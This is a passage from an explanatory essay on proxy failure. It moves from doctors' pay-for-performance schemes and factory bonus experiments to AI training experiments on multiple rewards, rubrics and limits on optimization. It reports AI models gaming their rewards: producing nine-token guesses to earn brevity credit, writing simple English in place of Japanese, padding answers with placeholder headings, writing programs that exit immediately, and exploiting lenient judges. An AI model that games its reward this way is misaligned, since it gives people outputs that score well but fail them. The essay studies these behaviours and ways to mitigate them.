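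The rewarded figures are open to doubt. Blood pressure readings that counted toward payment tended to be lower than readings at other times of year, and to be right at the target. Two outcomes that practices didn't report for payment provide a more independent check, as a held-back indicator would. Over three years, hospital admissions that good primary care should prevent fell by 7.7 per cent for conditions in the scheme, relative to similar admissions for other conditions. But deaths from the conditions in the scheme didn't fall faster than a comparison with other countries would predict. Other policies were also changing at the time, and Ho and colleagues are cautious about crediting the scheme with the drop in admissions.

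### Taking the payments away

If strong rewards cause doctors to neglect unrewarded care, weakening the rewards might reverse this. The scheme's managers made this testable when they dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland ended the payments altogether in 2016.

Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, used complete records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients to follow 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and six that kept them. Documented quality fell on all 12 within a year. The largest drops were in indicators for health advice, one of which fell by about 62 percentage points.

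Much of a drop that large could be missing paperwork, because a doctor may still tell a patient to exercise more but stop recording the advice. The researchers accept this explanation for some indicators, but they point out in the University of Dundee's *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care* that measures based on laboratory tests also fell. A test that nobody orders leaves no result, so at least part of the decline was in the care that patients received.

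Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared Scotland with England, where the payments continued, to separate the effect of withdrawal from other changes in the health service. Their data started with 979 Scottish practices and 7,921 English ones. The last row of the table shows Ho and colleagues' combined evidence on withdrawal, with the typical indicator 12.8 points below trend after three years. The loss varied widely by type of care, from 2.8 points for treatments such as flu vaccination to 12.7 for control of conditions such as high blood pressure and 46.1 for complex tasks that need a separate appointment, such as diabetic foot screening.

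These are large losses for a policy of weaker incentives, but they may overstate what an assembly would lose by choosing restraint from the beginning. Ho and colleagues were able to compare the start and end of payments for 14 groups of similar indicators. Three years after payments began, the typical indicator was 1.4 points above trend, and three years after they ended, it was 3.9 points below. The comparison is rough, because payments began while care was improving and ended while it was stable. Payment may have weakened doctors' own motivation, so that ending it did not restore their earlier behaviour. If so, starting with weak incentives is safer than introducing strong ones and relaxing them later.

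Stopping payments did not always have this result. Ho and colleagues mention a study that found simple tasks changed little after payments for them ended, although the same tasks were still rewarded under other indicators. By contrast, *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) found that checks of weight, cholesterol and drinking among people with serious mental illness changed immediately when payments for them stopped, and again when payments returned.

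None of this shows whether unrewarded care recovered. Pulse, a magazine for doctors, reports that Minchin and colleagues saw "little change" in the six indicators that kept their payments, so doctors don't seem to have put the effort they saved into raising their remaining scores. They may have used it to listen to patients, or to go home on time. Ho and colleagues found data on never-rewarded care only from the start of the scheme, so these studies don't directly test the half of the argument that matters most for restraint.

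*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) studied Tower Hamlets in east London, where practices could leave the national scheme without losing money and join a local one meant to encourage more holistic care. Of 36 practices, 29 left. Their measured performance fell by a small but statistically significant amount compared with the seven that stayed. This comparison, too, uses only the national scheme's indicators, so it would miss any benefit to patients from more holistic care that those indicators don't measure. The practices also chose whether to leave, so those that left may have differed from the rest to begin with.

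Minchin advises health services to keep monitoring quality after they withdraw payments. That would turn a rewarded indicator into a held-back one. The services could see how far the measured care had fallen, but they would need another source to learn whether anything had improved in return.

### A secret inspection in Chinese factories

The doctors' scheme had no control group at the start, and researchers could use only what the medical records contained. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided both problems with an experiment on 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed clocks and alarm devices or did other simple manual jobs. Managers counted each worker's output but checked at most 5 per cent of it for quality, and they didn't record who had made a faulty item.

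After a baseline period of three to eight hours, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output, and in one session the bonus was about 40 per cent of ordinary pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and inspectors secretly examined everything they made. The secret inspections were close to the concealed measures that *Building less-flawed metrics* recommends as a defence against gaming, but here they were used only to observe.

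The bonus raised output by 16 per cent compared with the encouraging letter. Hong and colleagues estimate that it also raised the defect rate by 72 per cent, using a statistical model that compares each worker with his or her own record at other times. The simple averages show a smaller increase. Workers made 0.9 per cent of all the mistakes they could have made in the baseline period, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. The difference between the letter and the bonus narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The 72 per cent estimate uses the logarithm of the defect rate, which is undefined for the quarter or so of hourly records with no defects, though the researchers report that their way of handling these zeros doesn't account for the result.

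Whether the factories gained depends on how much harm a defect does. On the simple averages, workers made about 1.2 mistakes for every 100 steps that could go wrong under the encouraging letter. With the bonus they completed about 116 steps and made about 1.9 mistakes, so they did roughly 15 more steps correctly and 0.7 more wrongly. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory lost out only if a mistake did more than about 20 times as much harm as a correct step did good. That is unlikely for a crooked label on a wall clock but quite possible for a fault in an alarm. The output figures are the same in both cases, as with the invoices that damage neighbourhood ties.

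The encouraging letter on its own raised output by about 9 per cent over the baseline, more than a third of the full increase under the bonus. It had no detectable effect on defects in the model that compares workers with themselves. Supporters of restraint would hope for this result from mild pressure, but the letter may have worked by making workers feel watched, which has little to do with weaker incentives.

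The effect also depended on how the factories normally paid their workers. Among hourly workers, the bonus raised output by 29 per cent and defects by 97 per cent. Workers who already earned a piece rate, meaning a fixed sum for each unit, produced only 3.7 per cent more, and their defects didn't change significantly. The version of the paper that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 also reports a significant loss of quality only for hourly workers.

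Quality may still suffer under piece rates. Hong and colleagues speculate that these workers were already producing about as much as they could. In their model, a worker on a piece rate has also already shifted some effort away from quality, so a further bonus diverts less. A researcher testing a new bonus at such a factory would find almost no damage, because most of it would have happened years earlier. An assembly that checks only the effects of its latest indicator could miss earlier damage in the same way.

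### When the unrewarded work survives

Hong and colleagues contrast their result with a longer list of studies that found little or no loss on the unrewarded task. Hossain and List had earlier run a similar experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work. Output rose without a loss of quality. In another well-known case, a company that paid its workers for each car windshield they installed made them redo faulty ones at their own cost.

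Hong and colleagues think the important difference is whether the employer can observe the unrewarded work. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have reason to do well any work the boss might notice, even if it doesn't affect this month's pay. A study of academic referees fits this explanation. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to send their reports before a deadline, reports arrived much faster. The quality of the referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their reports to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

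This gives some support to a weaker form of wider measurement, in which an employer observes more of the job without tying pay to what it observes. Hong and colleagues recommend this where it is hard to reward every part of a job. The employer still has to know what to observe. The approach also relies on workers expecting that a bad report will eventually have consequences, so they still have some incentive to do the observed task well.

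Experiments in schools have similarly mixed results. In Kenya and India, researchers paid teachers according to their students' performance. Students did better on the rewarded measures and no worse on the unrewarded ones the researchers tracked. Another experiment paid the students themselves, and low achievers did worse on unrewarded work while high achievers didn't. Hong and colleagues doubt that this experiment is a fair test of the theory, since students benefit from studying whether or not they are paid.

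Chicago schools show a different kind of loss, in which cheating raised test scores without any learning. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers or administrators who had cheated on standardized tests, for instance by changing students' answers. They searched for classrooms with both unexpected jumps and falls in scores and suspicious patterns in the answers. They estimate that serious cheating happened in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year, and that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They detected it using information that the schools collected but didn't reward, which is a form of held-back measurement, though a careful cheat could learn to defeat it.

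Jacob and Levitt add that the danger is greatest when incentives are strong and a sharp line separates success from failure. This is a problem for satisficing, at least with people, because a threshold removes the pressure on anyone safely above it but concentrates it on those just below. A school that earns credit for each student who passes has little reason to help a student who is certain to pass or certain to fail, and the most reason to bend the rules for one who is a mark short. Blood pressure readings exactly at the payment target suggest that doctors behave the same way.

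### What researchers could observe

All of these studies are limited to values that somebody eventually measured. Doran and colleagues could follow 19 unrewarded kinds of care because medical records covered them both before and after 2004. Hong and colleagues knew to inspect for defects because anyone who runs a factory knows that defects matter. These values were unmeasured only in the sense that the targets didn't reward them.

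Researchers who think of a value later also need data on it from before the change. Family doctors can advise women with epilepsy about their medication before they become pregnant, and the QOF eventually began rewarding this. As Ho and colleagues note, practices hadn't routinely recorded such advice until then, so nobody can say how much the payments increased it. Recorded advice fell sharply when the payments ended, perhaps only because doctors went back to giving it without writing it down.

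The losses researchers found are probably smaller than those they couldn't look for. Care recorded in a medical file tends to resemble the care that earns money, so halo effects are more likely. The doctor or a colleague can also see a gap in the file, but a patient's unspoken second worry leaves no trace. Researchers choose to study places where they expect harm, which creates a bias in the other direction, but that bias can't affect values that no one expected to be at risk.

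Open-ended interviews come closest to detecting an unmeasured value. Practice staff said they paid less attention to patients' concerns, and they weren't answering a question about any indicator in the scheme. Residents interviewed after the municipal counter closed might likewise mention the queue, but the interviews wouldn't show how many quarrels it had settled.

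## Experiments that give AI systems more reward signals

Researchers can train copies of the same AI model on different rewards and compare what they do, whereas nobody could run the doctors' scheme once with a short list of targets and again with a long one. The models in these experiments only write summaries, translations, computer programs and medical advice, but training pushes them toward a high score much harder than a bonus pushes a doctor.

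### How designers combine several signals

Training usually needs a single number for each output, so designers have to combine their reward signals. For example, a steward might score three plans for the region on both income and neighbourhood ties.

| Plan | Income | Ties | Average | Worst score | Sum with ties counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
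| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

A steward that maximizes the average score chooses A. If it maximizes the worst score, or gives ties double weight, it chooses C. Designers can also set a constraint, such as a minimum of 3 for ties, and have the steward maximize income within it, in which case it chooses B. In training, they often enforce a constraint with a weight that rises while the system violates the constraint and falls once it complies.

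A rubric is a checklist for judging an output. Another AI model marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is the share of available points the output earns. A rubric for the steward's plans might check whether every village keeps a clinic within half an hour's travel.

All these methods turn many human aims into one score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call this compression and point out that outputs as different as a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Two plans that differ only in whether they keep the queue at the municipal counter would also score the same.

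### Measuring one value repeatedly, or several values

Researchers often call any reward with several parts a multiple-reward system, but adding a signal widens coverage only if it measures a different value. Five surveys of neighbourhood ties are five noisy measurements of one value, and taking the lowest of their scores guards against a survey that overstates them. Income is a different value from ties, so taking the lower of those two scores forces the steward to balance them.

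Repeated measurement has limits even for the value it measures, because it can't remove a flaw that every measurement shares, such as the income surveys' reliance on counting invoices. A steward that searches for high scores will tend to find plans that exploit that flaw.

### Groups of reward models

A reward model learns to score an AI system's outputs, usually from people's choices between pairs of outputs. An ensemble combines several reward models for the same task, so it is a form of repeated measurement. Using synthetic preference labels, Coste, Anwar, Kirk and Krueger argued in *Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization* (2023) that ensembles effectively reduce proxy failure, which is often called overoptimization in AI training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human judgments in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

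Researchers trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the sample of text it learns from. They then trained each model to score outputs, repeating this five times per model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two reward models built from different language models each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and chat replies. Combining reward models in an ensemble can help because they make some different mistakes.

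In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the candidate that a single large reward model scored highest beat the original system's output 85.3 per cent of the time. Choosing by the average score of five models from the same original seed raised this to 87.3 per cent, and using five models from different seeds raised it to 90 per cent. Choosing by the lowest of the five scores generally worked less well than combining them in other ways.

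All five reward models shared some errors. Chat systems trained with an ensemble began writing about half their answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of answers in the human preference data were lists. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length. Those rewarded for agreeing with the source text became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because including fewer details leaves less room for error. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models can all extrapolate in the same mistaken way when outputs differ greatly from their training data.

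The researchers judged success with two models outside the reward, a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences and Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences. Both were meant to measure the same quality as the ensemble, so neither could stand in for a different value. PaLM 2 detected more decline, which suggests that a check built from the same data misses some of the same problems as the reward. The overuse of lists and the missing numbers are closer to unmeasured values, because no signal tracked them and the researchers found them by examining the outputs.

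A mathematics experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) has a more exact outside measure: accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Several AI models evaluated a system's solutions, and their combined judgment was its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward did not use the known answers, but the evaluators were supposed to assess correctness. The experiment therefore shows that several judges can fail together on a value they are all meant to measure.

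### Balancing different objectives

Most recent experiments on different objectives use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method. The model writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

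*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if designers add several rewards without rescaling them, GRPO mostly optimizes whichever varies most. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives correlations with the training signal of about 0.20 and 0.98. The MO-GRPO method standardizes each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

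The MO-GRPO paper tests its method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. These are different values, so the experiment measures a wider range of values than a single reward would. Under ordinary GRPO, a small Llama model learned to raise its Japanese readability score by avoiding difficult words, and eventually it sometimes wrote simple English instead of Japanese. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability rose only to 0.69, but accuracy also rose slightly, to 0.66.

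Ichihara and colleagues judged overall success by having GPT-4o-mini compare the translations with those of the untrained system, a test that was not part of the reward. The GRPO system won 35.6 per cent of these comparisons and the MO-GRPO system won 68.8 per cent. However, GPT-4o-mini's instructions covered accuracy and readability, so the comparisons mainly measured the same two values in another way. With a model specialized in Japanese, ordinary GRPO also beat the untrained system, winning 66 per cent of comparisons, while MO-GRPO won 76.8 per cent.

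The Chinese translations better show what happens to a value nobody listed. The designers did not separately reward writing in Chinese, presumably because they took it for granted. Before training, the Llama model's output was not in Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time. GRPO raised this to 68.7 per cent, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6 per cent. Balancing the rewards seems to have kept the output in Chinese because the accuracy score partly reflected the language used and now had enough influence on training.

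Ichihara and colleagues then added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, which cut GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output to 1.2 per cent and raised its win rate from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74 per cent. The new indicator fixed the problem almost completely, but someone first had to notice the problem and know how to detect it. Someone who reads Chinese can notice this failure in seconds, whereas the loss of the queue might go unnoticed for years.

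A third experiment used two rewards: a general quality score, which tends to favour long answers, and a score for keeping to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed the model. For one system, the quality score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers argue that staying close to the original model is the best response when both objectives matter and conflict. If so, conflicting indicators can restrain a system without a separate penalty for change. But the experiment measured only the two rewards, so it doesn't show what happened to anything else.

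### When an added reward defeats the original one

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) ask whether a system can lose a value that has its own accurate reward. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In a second setting, they replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately flawed one for any negative answer, although only about 5 per cent of the correct answers were negative.

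The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved at least once in four attempts.

| Reward in training | Solved, with brevity as second reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative answers as second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
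| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Worse of the two scores | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Constraint with adjustable weight | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| Second reward only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

When the second reward was for brevity, most methods taught the model to state only a guess, in nine tokens. The model made almost every answer negative when the rewards for correctness and for negative answers had equal weight.

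Adding the rewards for correctness and brevity with equal weight fails because correctness is much harder to achieve. In one example from Li and colleagues, a model that focuses on brevity is always brief and has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, so its expected reward is 1.10. A model that works the problem out has a 91 per cent chance of being correct and a 10 per cent chance of being brief, so its expected reward is 1.01. GRPO therefore eventually favours the brief guess. If people value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the guess is worth 0.19 to them and the worked answer 0.83.

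Giving the easy reward a small weight may not help, because GRPO's standardization can cancel the weight. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is brief. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the brief answer gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the brief answer's score is about 2.65, the same as with a weight of 1. In the setting with negative answers, a weight of 0.1 worked for Qwen3-4B, but every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 failed for a smaller model.

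The constraint in the table is a method that Li and colleagues adapted to their own training setup from one Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2024. Its failure here doesn't show that the original method would fail on the tasks it was made for. Using the worse of the two scores gives no credit for brevity alone, so it failed for a different reason than the sum. It also gives no credit for a correct answer that is too long, and only 0.3 per cent of the model's answers before training were both correct and short. Lucky guesses were therefore probably the easiest way to earn any reward.

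The last row of the table shows Trust-Anchored Gating, the method Li and colleagues propose. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct but long answer gets 0.5, and a correct and short answer gets 1, so brevity raises the reward only when the answer is correct. The method kept most of the gain in correctness and produced answers 44 per cent shorter than training on correctness alone did.

To decide which reward to use first, they briefly train a separate copy of the model on each one and start with the reward whose copy has the smallest KL divergence from the original. They reason that an easily exploited reward tends to push the model toward behaviour it almost never showed before. Correctness came first by this test in all their settings, although they acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

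The results were similar in programming. When rewarded only for correctness, Qwen3-4B solved 59.3 per cent of problems at least once in four attempts. Adding an equal reward for speed reduced this to 35 per cent, while the gated reward kept it at 59.5 per cent and made the programs slightly faster. When the second reward was for finishing within three milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the model mostly wrote programs that exited immediately.

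In all these runs, correctness was both the measure of success and part of the reward, so the experiments don't test an unmeasured value. The second rewards were also artificial, and two of them were impossible or nearly impossible to combine with correct work. But the results undermine the assumption that a value is safe once it has an indicator. In the four-value region, each new indicator raised total value, whereas here a new indicator erased most of the gains from training on the old one.

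An assembly could face the same problem if it rewarded a steward for both fair and fast decisions on permits. Speed is easier to achieve, so fairness might suffer more than if nobody had measured speed. The assembly could make credit for speed depend on fairness, but this would be much harder with dozens of values and no agreement on which comes first. Li and colleagues leave the case of several primary objectives to future work.

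### Rubrics and the models that apply them

Rubrics contain many specific criteria, so they come closest to the broad dashboard that the UN expert group proposes. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers during training. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on questions that weren't used in training and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so they used it only for these checks.

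For the largest model, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized" but added little information.

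Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, so a trick that satisfied one criterion didn't always earn a reward. With half the criteria removed each time, the stronger judge's average score late in training rose from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. When they instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones, results in medicine were worse than with no intervention.

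Many criteria in a long rubric repeat each other. If three express the same requirement and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues found that grouping similar criteria and removing them together worked better than removing each one independently. Either way, the rubric covers the same values as before, so the method is closer to limiting optimization than to adding indicators. Li and colleagues report that the method didn't prevent severe losses of correctness when they tried it with three rewards.

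Claude Sonnet 4.6's marks did not count toward the reward, but it also marked answers against written rubrics. Its marks could show that the training judge was too lenient, but not that such rubrics leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two problems separately.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B to grade its answers against rubrics. Three better judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so they measured the same values again.

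With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly counted as satisfied, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent. In a typical mistake, GPT-4o-mini gave credit for an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, so a better judge removed much of this problem.

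To find out what the rubrics missed, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside models compare answers from the trained and original systems without a rubric. These comparisons were not part of the reward and could capture qualities the rubrics omitted, so they are the best stand-in for an unmeasured value in any of these experiments. The researchers focused on the medical system trained with the better judge. The three models preferred the trained system on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original system on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

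On a seven-point scale, the trained system gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. This is probably because about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and under 9 per cent was on verifying its claims or on things it should avoid. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion that rewards telling the patient to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer.

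Mahmoud and colleagues argue that designers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead. Similarly, an assembly can require a clinic, a school and a bus stop in every district, but it can't list every custom that a steward's plan might disrupt.

Two recent proposals aim to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses exact computer checks where possible and shows the judge only the information it needs for each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. The computer checks should reduce false credit. The repairs could add a missing criterion, but only if the search for defects reveals the gap.

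Mahmoud and colleagues also scored their medical systems on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. HealthBench was not part of the reward, so it worked as a held-back indicator. The HealthBench score of the system trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then fell, which was a useful warning. But the score of the system trained with the better judge kept rising until the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

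About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is also on things an answer should include, so it partly shares the training rubrics' blind spot. Overseers who relied on it would have seen no reason to stop. An open comparison detected the problem, although the judges were AI models and may have had their own biases. The judges also saw both answers, whereas an assembly could see the region only as the steward had left it, not as it would have been without the steward.

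## Experiments that restrain how far AI systems optimize

A limit on optimization is easiest to set when someone can see where further optimization starts to do harm. HealthBench did not show where that happens, but a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues did, and several later experiments build on it.

### Where the true score turns down

Asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the true scores. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

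The true score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, and found a formula for each way of optimizing:

best-of-n selection: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws affect the result as the distance grows. The researchers chose the first formula using results from up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000.

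The formulas imply that stopping too soon usually loses less of the possible gain than going too far. With best-of-n selection, a system that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence still gets 75 per cent of the best possible gain, while one that goes to four times the ideal gets none. With reinforcement learning, the figures are 85 per cent at a quarter of the ideal and 61 per cent at four times the ideal. If a steward using best-of-n selection got its best results by picking from 100 draft plans, picking from five or six would give about three quarters of the gain, and it would have to pick from about 5 million to lose it all. Best-of-n selection obeys a bound like the quantilizer's, so this is also indirect evidence that mild selection like the quantilizer's can capture much of the benefit.

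More preference data and larger proxies raised the true score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. An optimized model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but their true scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The similar peaks are mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and Pan and colleagues found that larger agents often exploited their faulty rewards more.

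Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which made training settle closer to the starting model. At any given distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the true score, so it worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The researchers had to look at the gold score to find the best stopping point on these curves. Also, everything that affects the gold score can influence the choices the proxies learn from, so the proxies' errors come from their limited size and data rather than from deliberate omissions. A steward whose indicators leave out neighbourhood ties has a different problem, which more data of the same kind wouldn't solve.

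*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a system should be allowed to move, given the number of comparisons behind its proxy. A reliable rule for this would let designers set the limit without seeing the true score. It would help with errors caused by too few comparisons, but the number of comparisons carries no information about a value that none of the judges considered.

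### Limiting where a system ends up

A KL penalty usually compares a system's actions with the baseline's, one decision at a time. As the example of the ten clinics showed, many small, permitted changes can add up to a disaster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose instead limiting the change in a policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. In one of their simulations, a system that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the baseline in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A limit on occupancy takes the change in glucose into account.

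They also replace KL with another measure of distance, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If the system does something with probability p and the baseline does it with probability b, then

χ² = Σ p²/b − 1,

summed over everything the system might do. This penalizes rare behaviour much more heavily. In the earlier example, a KL limit matched to a quantilizer with q = 0.1 let the steward choose a one-in-a-million plan about once in five decisions. The matching χ² limit is 9, and it allows that plan only about three times in 1,000 decisions, though the quantilizer itself is still far stricter.

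Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the baseline's behaviour. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the baseline and in units of its standard deviations. With r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the formula gives −0.25, so people could end up worse off.

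Like the quantilizer bound, this guarantee doesn't require a list of what people value. But it covers only the total, so a large enough gain in income could still outweigh the loss of an unmeasured value. Designers also need to know r.

The researchers tested these limits in five settings, each with a faulty proxy. The traffic proxy rewarded average speed instead of short commutes, so self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps to keep the main road clear. The insulin proxy put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. A robot meant to water tomatoes earned a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the plants looked watered. In the chat setting, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one was the true reward. The fifth setting was the epidemic simulator that Pan and colleagues used, whose proxy omits political cost.

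The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | Baseline | No restraint | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
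| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

Both kinds of limit prevented the collapse seen without restraint. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the occupancy limit also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action limit did not improve insulin treatment at all. For single chat replies, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are equivalent, so the chat row compares only KL with χ².

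The epidemic is the closest case to a steward with a missing indicator, because its proxy includes everything in the true reward except political cost. Restraint prevented most of the harm in this case, but the occupancy limit achieved only 11 per cent of the possible improvement. The best variant, a KL limit on the situations reached, achieved 21 per cent.

For all the restrained results in the table, Laidlaw and colleagues used the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which includes political cost. The results therefore show that a good strength exists, but not that designers could find it for a value nobody had measured. The comparison also doesn't include how much each limit reduced the proxy reward.

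### Preparing for the worst goal that fits the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that tuning by the true reward is infeasible in practice. Their method, Max-Min, trains a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all possible true rewards that have a given correlation r with the proxy across the baseline's behaviour.

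The worst case has an exact solution, so training doesn't have to try each possible reward. The policy maximizes the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the baseline's occupancy. The penalty's weight is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 if r is 0.9 and about 3.2 if r is 0.3, so the method restrains the system more when designers trust the proxy less.

A second version, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers have already listed, and is designed to handle errors in the weights. In the epidemic, the list contained infections, the severity of restrictions and how smoothly they changed, but not political cost.

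The true reward in this setting equals the proxy minus political cost, so subtracting the true reward from the proxy gives the political cost, which the proxy omits.

| Policy in the epidemic | Proxy score | Political cost | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −12.01 | 0 | −12.01 |
| Occupancy limit | −10.61 | 2.23 | −12.84 |
| Occupancy limit, more accurate distance | −11.06 | 0 | −11.06 |
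| Max-Min | −11.01 | 0 | −11.01 |
| Linear Max-Min | −5.93 | 3.97 | −9.90 |

Max-Min caused no political harm, but it gained only 1 point on the proxy, while Linear Max-Min gained about 6. Linear Max-Min also has the best true score, even though it did the most damage to the omitted value. It is the better choice for someone who cares only about the total, while Max-Min is better for someone who wants to protect whatever the indicators miss. This result fits how the two methods work, since Linear Max-Min guards only against mistakes about values already on the list.

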